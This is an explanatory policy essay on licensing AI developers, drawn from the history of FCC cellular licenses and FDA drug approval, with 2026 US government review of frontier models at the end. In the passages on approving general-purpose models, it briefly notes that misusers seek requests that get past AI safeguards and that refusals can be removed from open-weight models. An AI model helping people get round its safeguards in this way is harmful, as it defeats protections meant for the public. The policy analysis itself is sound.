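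Broadcasters and the leaders of the congressional committees that supervised the FCC opposed auctions for decades. The FCC switched from hearings to lotteries in 1981 and held its first auctions in 1994. But Coase's argument is mainly about who should get a license, and an auction does not determine how many licenses there should be. If the FCC had auctioned its two cellular licenses in each city, callers would still have had only two companies to choose from.

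### Two licenses per market

Cellular telephones were ready for use by the early 1970s, but Americans could not buy the service until 1983. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, blames the delay on the FCC's indecision. AT&T, which had invented the technology and ran most local telephone networks, argued that a single company in each area would use the spectrum most efficiently. Its would-be competitors wanted the FCC to keep AT&T out, because cellular phones might one day compete with its landlines. The FCC changed its position before settling on two licenses per area.

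In the 1980s, the U.S. Federal Communications Commission offered two cellular telephone licenses in each market. It gave one to the local telephone company without a contest. It planned to award the other by comparing applicants' proposals at hearings, but the legal disputes threatened to become unmanageable, so it encouraged applicants to form partnerships. In smaller markets it held lotteries. A group of dentists won the license for Cape Cod and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million.

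The telephone companies usually opened their networks a year or two before their competitors. Hausman found that this head start did no lasting harm, and by 1996 the competitor had overtaken the telephone company in many cities by offering plans that suited customers better. An incumbent with a reserved license can therefore lose its lead, at least to a rival that also has a license.

Hausman estimated what the delay cost consumers. He collected prices and subscriber numbers for the 30 largest metropolitan markets from 1989 to 1993 and calculated that a 10% price increase would reduce subscriptions by only about 5%. Customers who keep paying as the price rises must value the service at well above its price, and he counted the difference as their gain. By 1994 that gain was between $24 billion and $50 billion a year. He then estimated how much Americans lost in 1983 alone because cellular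 service had not started ten years earlier.

| Assumption about 1983 | Consumers' loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher, with fewer customers as a result | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher, and demand half the 1994 level | $16.7 billion |

Hausman put the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion, and an earlier study by three other economists had estimated $85 billion. Both figures assume that many callers in the 1970s and early 1980s would have wanted bulky, expensive phones, which is uncertain. Hausman also testified for the local telephone companies in a separate dispute over FCC rules, but the earlier study's similar result makes it less likely that this affected his estimate.

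The FCC lost much of that time deciding how many companies to license and which ones. A legislature that capped the number of AI developers would have to make the same two decisions while applicants lobbied it. Hausman could count every year of delay purely as a loss, because an earlier cellular network would not have endangered anyone. Advocates of a small AI field think a delay would also improve safety, so his method would measure the losses from a cap but not that possible benefit.

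### What callers paid

The FCC expected competition between two companies to lower the prices of both handsets and calls. Handset prices fell, but according to *Pricing Patterns of Cellular Phones and Phonecalls*, observers noticed that call prices did not.

Economists compare prices in such a market with the prices that different kinds of behavior would produce. Suppose serving a customer costs a company $50 a month, and a 1% price increase across the market loses 2% of customers. Strong competition would push the price down to about $50. Two companies that each set their output independently would charge about $67, and two that colluded perfectly would charge $100, the same as a monopoly. Researchers estimate demand and costs from data, then work out which kind of behavior best explains the observed prices.

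Parker and Röller (1997), in *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies*, applied this method to the American cellular market. The market suited the method because many separate cities had the same rules, and in each one the first network operated alone until the second opened. Their data covered monthly bills for 500 minutes of calls in the second half of the 1980s. They used the number of antenna sites as a proxy for each company's output because subscriber numbers were not available everywhere. In their 1994 working paper, they reported prices significantly above the competitive level and above what two independent rivals would charge.

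Parker and Röller attributed the high prices partly to multimarket contact and cross-ownership. Two companies that meet in many cities have a reason not to undercut each other in one, because the rival can retaliate in the others. Companies that jointly own a network in one city have a similar reason to avoid a price war elsewhere. In New York, NYNEX, Bell Atlantic and Sprint shared ownership of the telephone companies' network. Google and Amazon have similar ties to Anthropic, so a cap that left those companies as the main license holders would reproduce the conditions that Parker and Röller linked to high prices.

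*Product Market Competition and Lobbying Coordination in the U.S. Mobile Telecommunications Industry* (Jung and Duso, 2004) challenges the finding of collusion. It adds cellular companies' campaign contributions to the same market data, which cover 122 metropolitan areas from 1985 to 1988. Jung and Duso reasoned that companies lobby to reduce their costs, for example by getting states to relax restrictions on antennas, and that a study that ignores this will misjudge how they compete. When they included lobbying, average prices matched what two independent rivals would charge. In the example above, callers would have paid $67 instead of something closer to $100.

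Even on that reading, callers paid more than they would have in a competitive market. Jung and Duso also found that campaign contributions loosened state price limits and reduced the companies' costs, and the local Bell companies apparently saved the most. Stigler's theory of regulation predicts this kind of influence. The finding also suggests that if a government capped licenses and tried to compensate by controlling prices, the few license holders would lobby it.

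Miravete and Röller (2004), in *Estimating Price-Cost Markups Under Nonlinear Pricing Competition*, found that the margin between price and cost increased under the duopoly. This does not by itself show that prices were high, because margins also grow when costs fall faster than prices. *What do we know about duopolies?* compares countries in the 1980s and early 1990s and finds that the second company's effect on prices depended on how governments ran the contests for further licenses and whether the first two companies expected more competitors to enter. A law that capped the number of AI developers could therefore affect prices through its rules on future licenses as well as the initial number of licenses.

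### Six more licenses

Between December 1994 and January 1997, the FCC awarded six additional licenses in every market for a new generation of mobile service. *The Effect of Market Structure on Cellular Technology Adoption and Pricing* (Seim and Viard, 2011) compares the calling plans sold in the 100 largest markets in February 1996, when nearly all were still duopolies, with those sold in March 1998. By then the average market had more than four companies, though five markets had no new company and ten had four new ones.

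Some of that variation had little to do with how profitable a city was. A new company had to build a network of towers before it could sell anything, which took about two years on average, and longer where the territory was large or local zoning rules were strict. Seim and Viard therefore treated part of the difference in entry as accidental and used it to estimate the effect on prices. Prices fell more where more companies had entered, and customers who made many calls gained most. The established companies also replaced their analog service with digital service sooner, which accounted for about a third of the total effect of entry.

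Across the country, the average price of a minute fell from nearly 50 cents in 1994 to little more than 10 cents in 2002. Cheaper equipment and heavier use contributed to that fall, so it was not all due to the new licenses. Seim and Viard's comparison between cities is better evidence of the licenses' effect, because every city had access to the same equipment.

The cellular record confirms that a cap of two licenses raises prices and can slow the adoption of new technology. Competition that pushed companies to adopt new technology faster was good for phone customers, but advocates of a small AI field consider that speed dangerous. The record therefore supports both sides of the argument over AI.

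### Limits on what one company may hold

A fixed number of licenses does not guarantee a fixed number of companies, because one company can buy several. In 1994 the FCC therefore adopted a spectrum cap, which limited how much spectrum one company could control in any area. *A General Framework for Competitive Analysis in Wireless Telecommunications* gives the limit as 45 MHz across cellular, personal communications services (PCS) and specialized mobile radio combined. These services had about 180 MHz in total, so an area where all of it was in use had at least four companies. The cap also kept cellular companies, which already had 25 MHz each, from buying the largest PCS licenses in their own areas, because adding 30 MHz would have put them over the limit.

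The FCC raised the limit on how much spectrum one company could hold in 2001 and dropped it in 2003, and has since reviewed each purchase separately. Six companies had national networks in 2003, and three do now. The end of the limit only partly explains the decline, since national networks are expensive enough to favor large companies and the antitrust authorities approved every merger. But a fixed limit would have stopped some of those mergers unless the companies sold spectrum. Case-by-case review let officials accept each merger on its own merits as the number of companies fell.

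An equivalent rule for AI could limit each licensee's share of the computing power that all licensees use. If the limit were a quarter, as it was for spectrum, there would always be at least four developers. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had 28% of the five leaders' combined capacity and Google DeepMind 26%, so both would have been slightly over the limit. The limit would also slow the leader, though it would work badly if a licensee could rent unlimited computing power from a company whose capacity wasn't counted.

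### Licenses reserved for newcomers

In 2000, the British government auctioned five licenses for third-generation mobile service and reserved the largest for a company not yet in the market. If the four companies that already had national networks could have bid on all five, newcomers would have expected to lose, and some might not have bid. Nine newcomers entered the auction, which raised £22.5 billion. The Canadian company TIW won the reserved license for £4.4 billion with backing from Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong, which used the license to launch a network called 3 in 2003.

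The Netherlands held an auction that summer with five licenses and five established companies, but it did not reserve a license for a newcomer. Most potential newcomers partnered with an established company instead of bidding against it, and the established companies won all five licenses. The Dutch auction raised about a quarter as much per inhabitant as the British one. The comparison is not exact, since investors' enthusiasm for mobile internet was already fading, but it suggests that reserving a license encourages newcomers to compete.

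The company that won the reserved British license was a real competitor for more than twenty years. In 2025 it merged with Vodafone, one of the four incumbents of 2000, leaving Britain with three mobile networks. The reservation applied only to the award of the license, so it could not prevent the merger.

American regulators had less success with a similar idea. They reserved some of the new licenses of the 1990s for small businesses and let the winners pay in installments. Several bid more than they could raise and went bankrupt. Seim and Viard count 347 licenses that went unused until the FCC auctioned them again in April 1999. The largest of the bankrupt companies, NextWave, had bid $4.7 billion. The FCC tried to take back NextWave's licenses, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that bankruptcy law barred it from canceling them merely because the company had not paid. NextWave later sold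 many of them to established carriers at a profit.

A reserved AI license would be more vulnerable to this problem, because a newcomer would need billions of dollars for computing power on top of the cost of the license. A government could avoid part of the problem by charging nothing for the reserved license and requiring by statute that a bankrupt licensee return it. It would still have to judge which applicant could afford to train a frontier model.

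### Making Dish a fourth carrier

When T-Mobile bought Sprint in April 2020, the number of American companies with national mobile networks fell from four to three. The Justice Department had allowed the merger on condition that Dish, a satellite television company, become the new fourth carrier. Dish, which already owned many unused spectrum licenses, bought more spectrum and Sprint's prepaid brand, Boost Mobile, and promised to build a national 5G network. While building it, Dish relied on buying access to the networks of T-Mobile and later AT&T, two of the companies it was supposed to compete with.

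Dish said its network reached 70% of the population by the June 2023 deadline, but it never attracted enough customers to pay for the network. Boost had about 9 million subscribers when Dish bought it and 7.5 million in early 2026. In 2025 the FCC opened inquiries into whether EchoStar, by then Dish's parent company, was using its licenses properly. EchoStar told a federal court that officials had instructed it to sell its spectrum or lose its licenses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026).

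EchoStar agreed to sell 50 MHz of spectrum to AT&T for $23 billion and 65 MHz to SpaceX for $19.6 billion. SpaceX wants the spectrum for a satellite service that connects directly to phones. The FCC approved both sales on May 12, 2026. According to PhoneArena's *FCC delivers a win for wireless subscribers*, the agency reasoned that EchoStar had failed to become a fourth company with its own network and was in no position to build more. The FCC also ordered EchoStar to set aside $2.4 billion for claims by tower owners and other suppliers, many of whom say Dish broke its contracts.

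Two EchoStar subsidiaries, including the one that had built the 5G network, filed for bankruptcy in June. In July a federal judge in Washington released Dish from its commitment to run a nationwide network (Law360, *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*). AT&T completed its purchase on July 28, and the SpaceX sale is due to close in 2027 (Broadband Breakfast, *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale*, 2026). Boost will continue as a brand, running largely on AT&T's network.

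The FCC's threat to revoke unused licenses worked, since the spectrum will now go to companies that expect to use it. But more than half of the money for it came from one of the three carriers Dish was meant to challenge, and the FCC had no fixed limit on holdings that would have blocked the sale. SpaceX may yet become a new kind of competitor. For now, the main result is a market with three national networks, which the Justice Department had tried to prevent.

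### How far the comparison holds for AI

Spectrum is scarce because only so many companies can transmit in one city without interfering with each other, although better equipment keeps raising the number. A sixth AI developer does not stop the other five from training models, so a cap would deliberately create scarcity. Coase's objection therefore seems even stronger against a cap on AI developers than against spectrum hearings. Advocates of a cap can answer that his comparison with land does not cover harm to people who never agreed to it, such as those who breathe a factory's smoke.

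Coase's approach suggests that a government could instead address that kind of harm by fixing the total amount of risky activity and issuing tradable permits for it, without deciding how many companies there should be. The government would need some measure of risk, and the nearest available is the computation used in training. But two developers can use the same amount of computation and take very different precautions, so a trade could increase the danger without changing the total computation. The richest companies would also buy most of the permits unless the law limited each company's share.

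Interference is also local and easy to notice. A station in Boston cannot disrupt one in Los Angeles at ordinary power levels, and listeners know about a conflict as soon as it happens. The FCC could therefore treat each city separately, learn from its mistakes and add licenses when two proved too few. A stolen AI model, however, can do harm anywhere, months after the theft. A government that licensed too many developers might not be able to undo the damage, which is a reason to start with fewer licenses than a spectrum regulator would. The drawback is that a low limit can last a long time, as the cellular duopoly did for more than ten years after the FCC first licensed it.

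The legal basis differs as well. Benjamin (2002), in *The Logic of Scarcity*, writes that the US Supreme Court lets the government regulate spectrum more freely than printing presses because it considers spectrum unusually scarce. He thinks a limit on the number of printing presses would almost certainly be unconstitutional. American courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech. If they decided it did, the government could not defend a cap on AI developers by citing scarcity that the cap itself created.

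High prices might be a smaller problem for AI than they were for cellular service. A caller in 1988 who disliked both cellular companies had to use a pager or a landline, whereas many customers of a frontier developer could switch to an open-weight model only a few months behind. They would lose that option if the cap also covered open-weight models, and it would do little for customers who needed the most capable models.

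### License terms worth copying

Limits on holdings and licenses reserved for newcomers could work for AI if they stayed in force after the first award. The law could count any merger or large shareholding between licensees against the limit, and require a licensee that wanted to leave to return its license instead of selling it to a competitor. The authority would then offer the license to newcomers first. These rules would have changed the outcome for both Dish and the British newcomer, though they might only have replaced a merger with a bankruptcy.

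Expiry dates have done little to open spectrum markets. American mobile licenses usually lasted ten years, but the FCC gave holders that had provided a proper service a strong expectation of renewal. Britain's third-generation licenses were due to end in 2021, but the government made them indefinite in return for yearly fees. Companies that have spent billions on a network can argue convincingly that they would stop investing if their licenses might not be renewed. AI developers would make the same argument, and Anthropic's $417 billion in commitments for future computing capacity shows how much they could have at stake.

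An AI license could expire sooner than a spectrum license, because chips lose their value within several years while radio towers last for decades. If five licenses had five-year terms and one expired each year, an open contest for it would give newcomers a regular chance without threatening every holder at once. The contest would need published criteria, such as a developer's security and incident record, to keep it from becoming another round of hearings in which the best-connected applicant wins.

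Build-out duties, which require a company to use its license or lose it, are the condition least suited to AI. The FCC required the new licensees of the 1990s to offer service to between a quarter and a third of the population in their areas within five years. A similar rule for AI would push a developer to start a large training run to keep its license, even if its own staff thought the run unsafe. A legislature worried about hoarding could instead require each license holder to maintain the staff, security and computing power that a frontier developer needs, and let it decide when to train.

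## How drug approval affects which firms can enter

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has never capped the number of drug companies. Any company may seek approval for a new drug, but it must prove that the drug is safe and works for a stated purpose. Approval covers only that drug. The drug industry therefore shows how much a demanding standard limits entry when the law sets no cap. Congress made the standard much stricter in 1962, and economists have argued about the effects ever since.

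### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA its results and a plan for human trials. The trials may start after 30 days if the FDA doesn't object and an ethics board approves the plan.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes the three phases that human trials normally have. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 people, lasts several months and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients for up to two years, to see whether it helps and what side effects it has. Phase 3 involves up to 3,000 volunteers and lasts one to four years. The FDA and the company agree beforehand on the endpoints, the measurable results that will count as success, such as a lower rate of heart attacks.

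The company then submits its evidence and asks for permission to sell the drug. FDA reviewers check the data, may inspect the company's records and sites, and sometimes consult outside experts. Because the company bears the burden of proof, the FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is dangerous. The review is the shortest part of the process. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) says that discovery and animal tests can take six years, human trials nine, and the review more than one.

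After approving a drug, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can change the drug's label, require more trials or take the drug off the market. Companies are slower to produce evidence once they can sell the drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

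### The fall in new drugs after 1962

Before 1962, companies had to show the FDA only that a drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to block it. Then thalidomide, a drug many pregnant women in Europe had taken, caused thousands of severe birth defects. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law, but some American doctors had received it for experiments. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required proof that a drug works, removed the 180-day limit and gave the FDA control over human trials.

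Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the new drugs that companies introduced each year before and after the change. Some were new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Most of the others combined existing ingredients.

| New drugs per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
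| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

To find out how much of the fall the amendments had caused, Peltzman estimated the number of new drugs that companies would have introduced without them. He assumed that the number of drugs companies want on the market depends on recent prescription sales and recent spending on doctors' services, and that each year companies close part of the gap between that number and the number already available. Using data for 1948–62, he estimated that they closed about two-thirds of the gap a year. His model predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

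That conclusion depends on a model with only 15 yearly observations. The number of new chemical entities had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model attributes that drop to market conditions and predicts a recovery, which didn't happen. But that may be because researchers were running out of easy discoveries, or because the thalidomide disaster made companies more cautious regardless of the law.

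Britain had no similar law in those years, so its figures provide a check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. By that comparison, American introductions in 1966–71 were 54% lower than they would have been without the amendments. Peltzman's model gives about 66% for the same years. He thinks the British comparison understates the effect, because companies that sold in both countries dropped some drugs when American approval became too expensive. On either estimate, the amendments explain most of the fall.

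Peltzman also estimated the effect on patients. He reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have weakened as doctors learned from experience. He concluded that patients lost far more from the absence of useful drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

The FDA's review of older drugs suggests that doctors learned more slowly than Peltzman assumed. By 1984 the agency had examined about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and found more than 1,000 ineffective. One of these, the antibiotic Panalba, was still among its maker's best-selling products when the FDA removed it in 1970. Peltzman also left the amendments' effect on drug safety to a separate study. For AI, where safety is the main reason for a license, that omission matters more than his estimate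 of wasted money.

### Large companies gained while small ones lost

Drug regulation hurt small companies most. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, grouped American drug companies by their research spending and used productivity trends in Britain to separate the FDA's influence from other changes. He found that regulation sharply reduced the research productivity of smaller companies. The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently benefited overall, because they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost in research. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, also found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as regulation raised its costs and risks.

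The cost of trials explains much of this. A 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the cost of developing a new drug at $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Most candidates fail, so a company also needs enough money to try again. If each candidate has a 20% chance of approval, a company that can afford only one has an 80% chance of ending up with nothing to sell, compared with 11% for a company that can afford ten. A rule that raises the cost of each attempt therefore does the most harm to companies that can afford only a few.

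Stigler's theory of regulation would predict Thomas's result, but the result doesn't show that the large companies got the law passed. Senator Kefauver, for whom the amendments are named, had spent years investigating the drug industry's prices, and Congress acted after the thalidomide disaster.

### Later applicants wait longer

The FDA's decisions can also favor companies already on the market. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), by Daniel Carpenter and six colleagues, measures how long the FDA took to approve 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006. The later a drug came to the market for a particular disease, the longer approval took. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry added 3.6 months to the expected wait.

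Capture could explain this pattern, if companies already selling a treatment persuaded officials to obstruct their rivals. Carpenter and his colleagues proposed another explanation, in which the regulator is uncertain about each drug and learns more the longer it waits. When no treatment exists, patients press for a quick decision, which makes it harder for the regulator to wait. Once a treatment is available, they press less, so the regulator can take more time with the next one. In this model, later drugs wait longer even if they are better than those already on sale.

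If companies were buying favors, the size of the effect should depend on which company applied. Carpenter and his colleagues found that it depended mainly on the disease, which favors the patient-pressure explanation. They studied only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so the results don't show whether the agency also refused later drugs more often.

A company's reputation may also affect how long its drugs spend in review. The blog post *FDA Serves Status* quotes a study of 884 applications from 1990 to 2004, in which drugs from companies with the highest scientific standing spent about 200 fewer days in review than drugs from a median company. But established companies may write better applications, which would shorten review without any favoritism.

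Review delays can discourage companies from starting to develop a drug. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, found that where past FDA reviews for a type of disease had taken three months longer, companies had on average one fewer drug in development for it. The delay may not be the whole cause, because some diseases are harder to treat, which could both lengthen reviews and put companies off.

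An AI agency could behave the same way even if nobody had captured it. Officials would feel pressure to approve the first model that could, for example, design a new class of medicines. When a sixth developer applied with a similar model, the public would already have five to choose from, and few people would complain if the review took longer.

### Who develops new drugs now

Small companies have recovered since the period that Thomas studied. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2021 that companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue had developed about a third of the new drugs approved since 2009. Companies with less than $500 million accounted for more than 70% of the nearly 3,000 drugs in Phase 3 trials. The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024, more than three times the yearly number in the late 1960s. The recent counts include some biological medicines,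 so the comparison isn't exact.

These companies entered without any reduction in the standard of proof, partly because trials are divided into phases. A company with no revenue can raise enough money for a Phase 1 trial, show investors the results and then raise more for Phase 2. It can hire contractors to run the trials, and a patent protects it if it succeeds. Many small companies then license their drug to a large one or sell themselves, so the company that discovers a drug is often not the one that sells it. Large companies still earn most of the industry's revenue.

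An AI developer can't divide its costs so neatly. It must pay for chips and a large training run before anyone knows what the model can do, and tests on a small model give only limited evidence about a bigger one. If the developer then sold itself to one of the leaders, the number of independent companies at the frontier would not increase. Drug approval supports the claim that newcomers can survive a strict license, but it gives less reason to expect that they would stay independent.

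### Copies that rely on earlier proof

For about two decades after 1962, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a newer drug usually had to run its own trials, even though another company had already proved that the drug worked. The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984 ended this duplication. A generic manufacturer now has to show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and that the body absorbs it at about the same rate and to the same extent. Studies of a few dozen healthy volunteers are often enough. Generics made up about 19% of American prescriptions in 1984 and make up about 90% today.

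Congress protected the original companies in return. They can recover some of the patent time lost to trials and review, and for a set period the FDA may not approve copies that rely on their data. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress* counts 16 kinds of exclusivity, including 12 years for biological medicines and 7 for drugs that treat rare diseases. Each works like a temporary limit of one seller per drug. Other companies may still develop different drugs for the same disease.

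Easier entry for generic drugs lowers prices but also reduces the reward for inventing new drugs. *Peltzman Revisited* studies the years after 2017, when Congress renewed the fees for generic drugs and the FDA made entry easier. More manufacturers entered and prices fell. The paper estimates that this discouraged some innovation, but that consumers gained more from the competition than they lost.

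### Fees and reputation

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 requires companies to pay the FDA for reviewing their drugs, and the agency promises in return to meet deadlines. The FDA's budget was about $8 billion in 2023, and the Ada Lovelace Institute puts the share from industry fees at around half. Fees have recently paid for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025. The law waives the fee for a small company's first application, so the fee itself rarely keeps a newcomer out.

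Critics worry more about the industry's influence on the FDA. The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), a memo based on a meeting of experts, points out that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees. The agency also negotiates its deadlines with the industry before Congress renews the fee law every five years. Defenders reply that the fees pay for reviewers and that patients also suffer when reviews are slow. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports Carpenter's view that the flaws come from laws meant to balance safety with speed, rather than from greedy companies or incompetent officials.

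Carpenter and two colleagues tested the effect of the deadlines in a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, which suggests that reviewers had hurried. FDA officials disputed some of the data. The study of 1,080 drugs found that the 1992 law had not changed the advantage of early entrants. Together, this evidence suggests that the fees rushed the agency more than they turned it against newcomers. An AI agency could take industry money more safely if Congress set the fees and deadlines itself and kept the companies out of the negotiations.

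Carpenter argues that the FDA's concern for its reputation also protects it from capture. *Reputation and Power* (2010) traces the agency's authority to the respect that doctors, scientists, patients and politicians have for it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve thalidomide, became a national hero, and Congress gave the agency more power. Officials who remember this have a reason to refuse a doubtful drug even when the applicant is rich. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies also have a reason to behave, because their profits depend on drugs that the FDA has yet to approve.

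Concern for its reputation doesn't always restrain the FDA. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because the drug cleared from the brain a protein suspected of causing the disease. None of the 11 outside advisers had voted that the main trial was adequate evidence that the drug helped patients. Medicare then refused to pay for it outside clinical trials, and the manufacturer stopped selling it in 2024. The AI Now Institute calls doctors and insurers a second line of defense, since they can reject a drug that the FDA should not have approved. AI has no equivalent yet, and a new AI agency would not have an established reputation to protect.

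### Approving a general-purpose model

Copying the FDA's approach for AI is difficult because a general-purpose model, unlike a typical medical product, has no specific use to test. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, illustrates approval with an imaginary medical device, software that guides a robotic arm to a patient's vein. The developer tests it on 50 patients in each of 15 clinics and aims for 98% accuracy, so the regulator can define failure in advance as more than 15 bad attempts out of 750. Nobody could write such a test for a general-purpose model, because its users may ask it to write software one minute and explain a blood test the next, and success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others.

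Rare harms are even harder to test for. If none of 3,000 trial volunteers has a certain reaction, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients will have it. The FDA can accept that uncertainty because the volunteers resemble future patients, and a rare reaction usually harms one patient at a time. But people who want to misuse an AI model search for requests that get past its safeguards, so thousands of harmless conversations are weak evidence that the model is safe, and one successful request could harm many people at once.

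The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute disagree about what regulators should approve. Ada Lovelace interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices. It recommends requiring approval before a developer releases a general model, with outside audits and notice of large training runs, and a further approval for high-risk applications. AI Now thinks the FDA's method fits applications best, because testers can check a product with a known purpose. It warns that regulators may be unable to identify a general model's possible harms in advance, and suggests that rules for systemic risk in finance may be a better guide. AI Now's experts did not agree on every point.

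AI Now is right about testing, but approving only applications would miss some of the dangers that led to calls for licensing. Someone who wants help with a weapon can ask a general chatbot without using a medical or legal product built on it. A regulator could instead test general models for a short list of dangerous abilities. It could, for example, give a harmless laboratory task to two groups of beginners, let one group use the model, and refuse approval if that group did much better. This test would give the regulator a measurable endpoint for one danger, but it could not show that the model's benefits outweigh its risks, which is what the FDA decides for each drug.

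Carpenter and Ezell list other conditions that make drug approval work. A molecule stays the same after approval, but other companies can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and nobody has settled when the result counts as a new product. An unreleased model can be stolen and used, whereas a failed drug in storage is harmless. Drug regulators also know which companies are running trials, because hospitals, insurers and patent offices keep records. Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for AI approval may not exist yet but could develop. The FDA began in 1906 with power to act only against drugs already on sale.

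Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval may work only if an industry already has few enough companies for a regulator to manage, though they admit that nobody has proved this. Critics usually object that approval itself reduces the number of companies. A manageable number need not be as small as five, since hundreds of companies apply to the FDA, although far fewer work on any one disease.

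High compliance costs are a problem in either case, and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. Delay could be a bigger problem. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application for review, while open-weight AI models have recently trailed the leading models by only about four months. A model held back for ten months could be obsolete before anyone could buy it.

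### A generic route for AI

The generic drug law could be a model for admitting newcomers without repeating every test. The closest equivalent would apply to exact copies. If a regulator had approved an open-weight model, another company could run the same file and use a digital fingerprint to prove that nobody had changed it. This would help companies that host models, but it would not add a developer, because the host would not have trained the model.

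A developer with its own model would need a different test. Unlike two pills with the same active ingredient, which work in the same way, two AI models with the same scores may have learned from different data and behave differently outside the tests. The regulator could instead compare the models' dangerous abilities. Suppose it approved a model after full testing, and millions of people then used that model for a year without a serious incident. A newcomer whose model was clearly weaker in biology, hacking and independent action could rely on that record and take a shorter set of tests. Many newcomers would qualify, because they usually trail the leaders. The leaders would pay for full testing at each new level of capability, which is roughly how the drug industry divides the cost between inventors and copiers.

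The FDA lets many new medical devices onto the market because they resemble an approved one. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes "predicate creep", in which successive comparisons drift away from the device that the agency first tested. If AI models were approved this way and each could be 10% more capable than the one it was compared with, the tenth new model would be about 2.6 times as capable as the original. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every new model to be compared with one that had passed the full tests.

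The shorter route would also have to cover safeguards, because a newcomer's model might have the same abilities as the approved one but refuse fewer dangerous requests. A company that published its model's weights could not stop users from removing the refusals, so a regulator could learn little about an open model from the record of a closed one with the same abilities. Open-weight developers could use the shorter route only if their models were safe without safeguards, or if the regulator had already approved an open model at least as capable.

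Legislators would also have to decide how long the first developer could keep its safety data to itself. The 12 years that biological medicines receive would make the route useless for AI. American pesticide law lets later applicants rely on an earlier company's data if they pay for it, with arbitration if the companies can't agree on a price. An AI law could require the same from the start, so that a newcomer paid part of the cost of the first tests and didn't have to wait. The regulator would still have to keep some of the data confidential, since a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would also help someone trying to build one.

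## How governments have used approval powers over AI models

Congress has not given any agency the kind of power over AI models that the FDA has over drugs. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless required a license for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic then withdrew both from all customers. That month the government also asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. China has required approval for public AI services since 2023, and India briefly demanded permission for untested models in 2024.

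### The order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected companies and agencies, so that they could repair their systems first. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models before release.

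Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else. "Trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get access next. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have the model before the public does.

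Companies reportedly lobbied the White House to cut the review from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that they argued a longer review would slow their releases. If open-weight developers trail the leaders by four months, a 30-day wait would use up a quarter of that lead and a 90-day wait three quarters of it.

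The order's disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" applies only to the section on the voluntary framework, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore still require a license under an older statute. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials took longer than 30 days.

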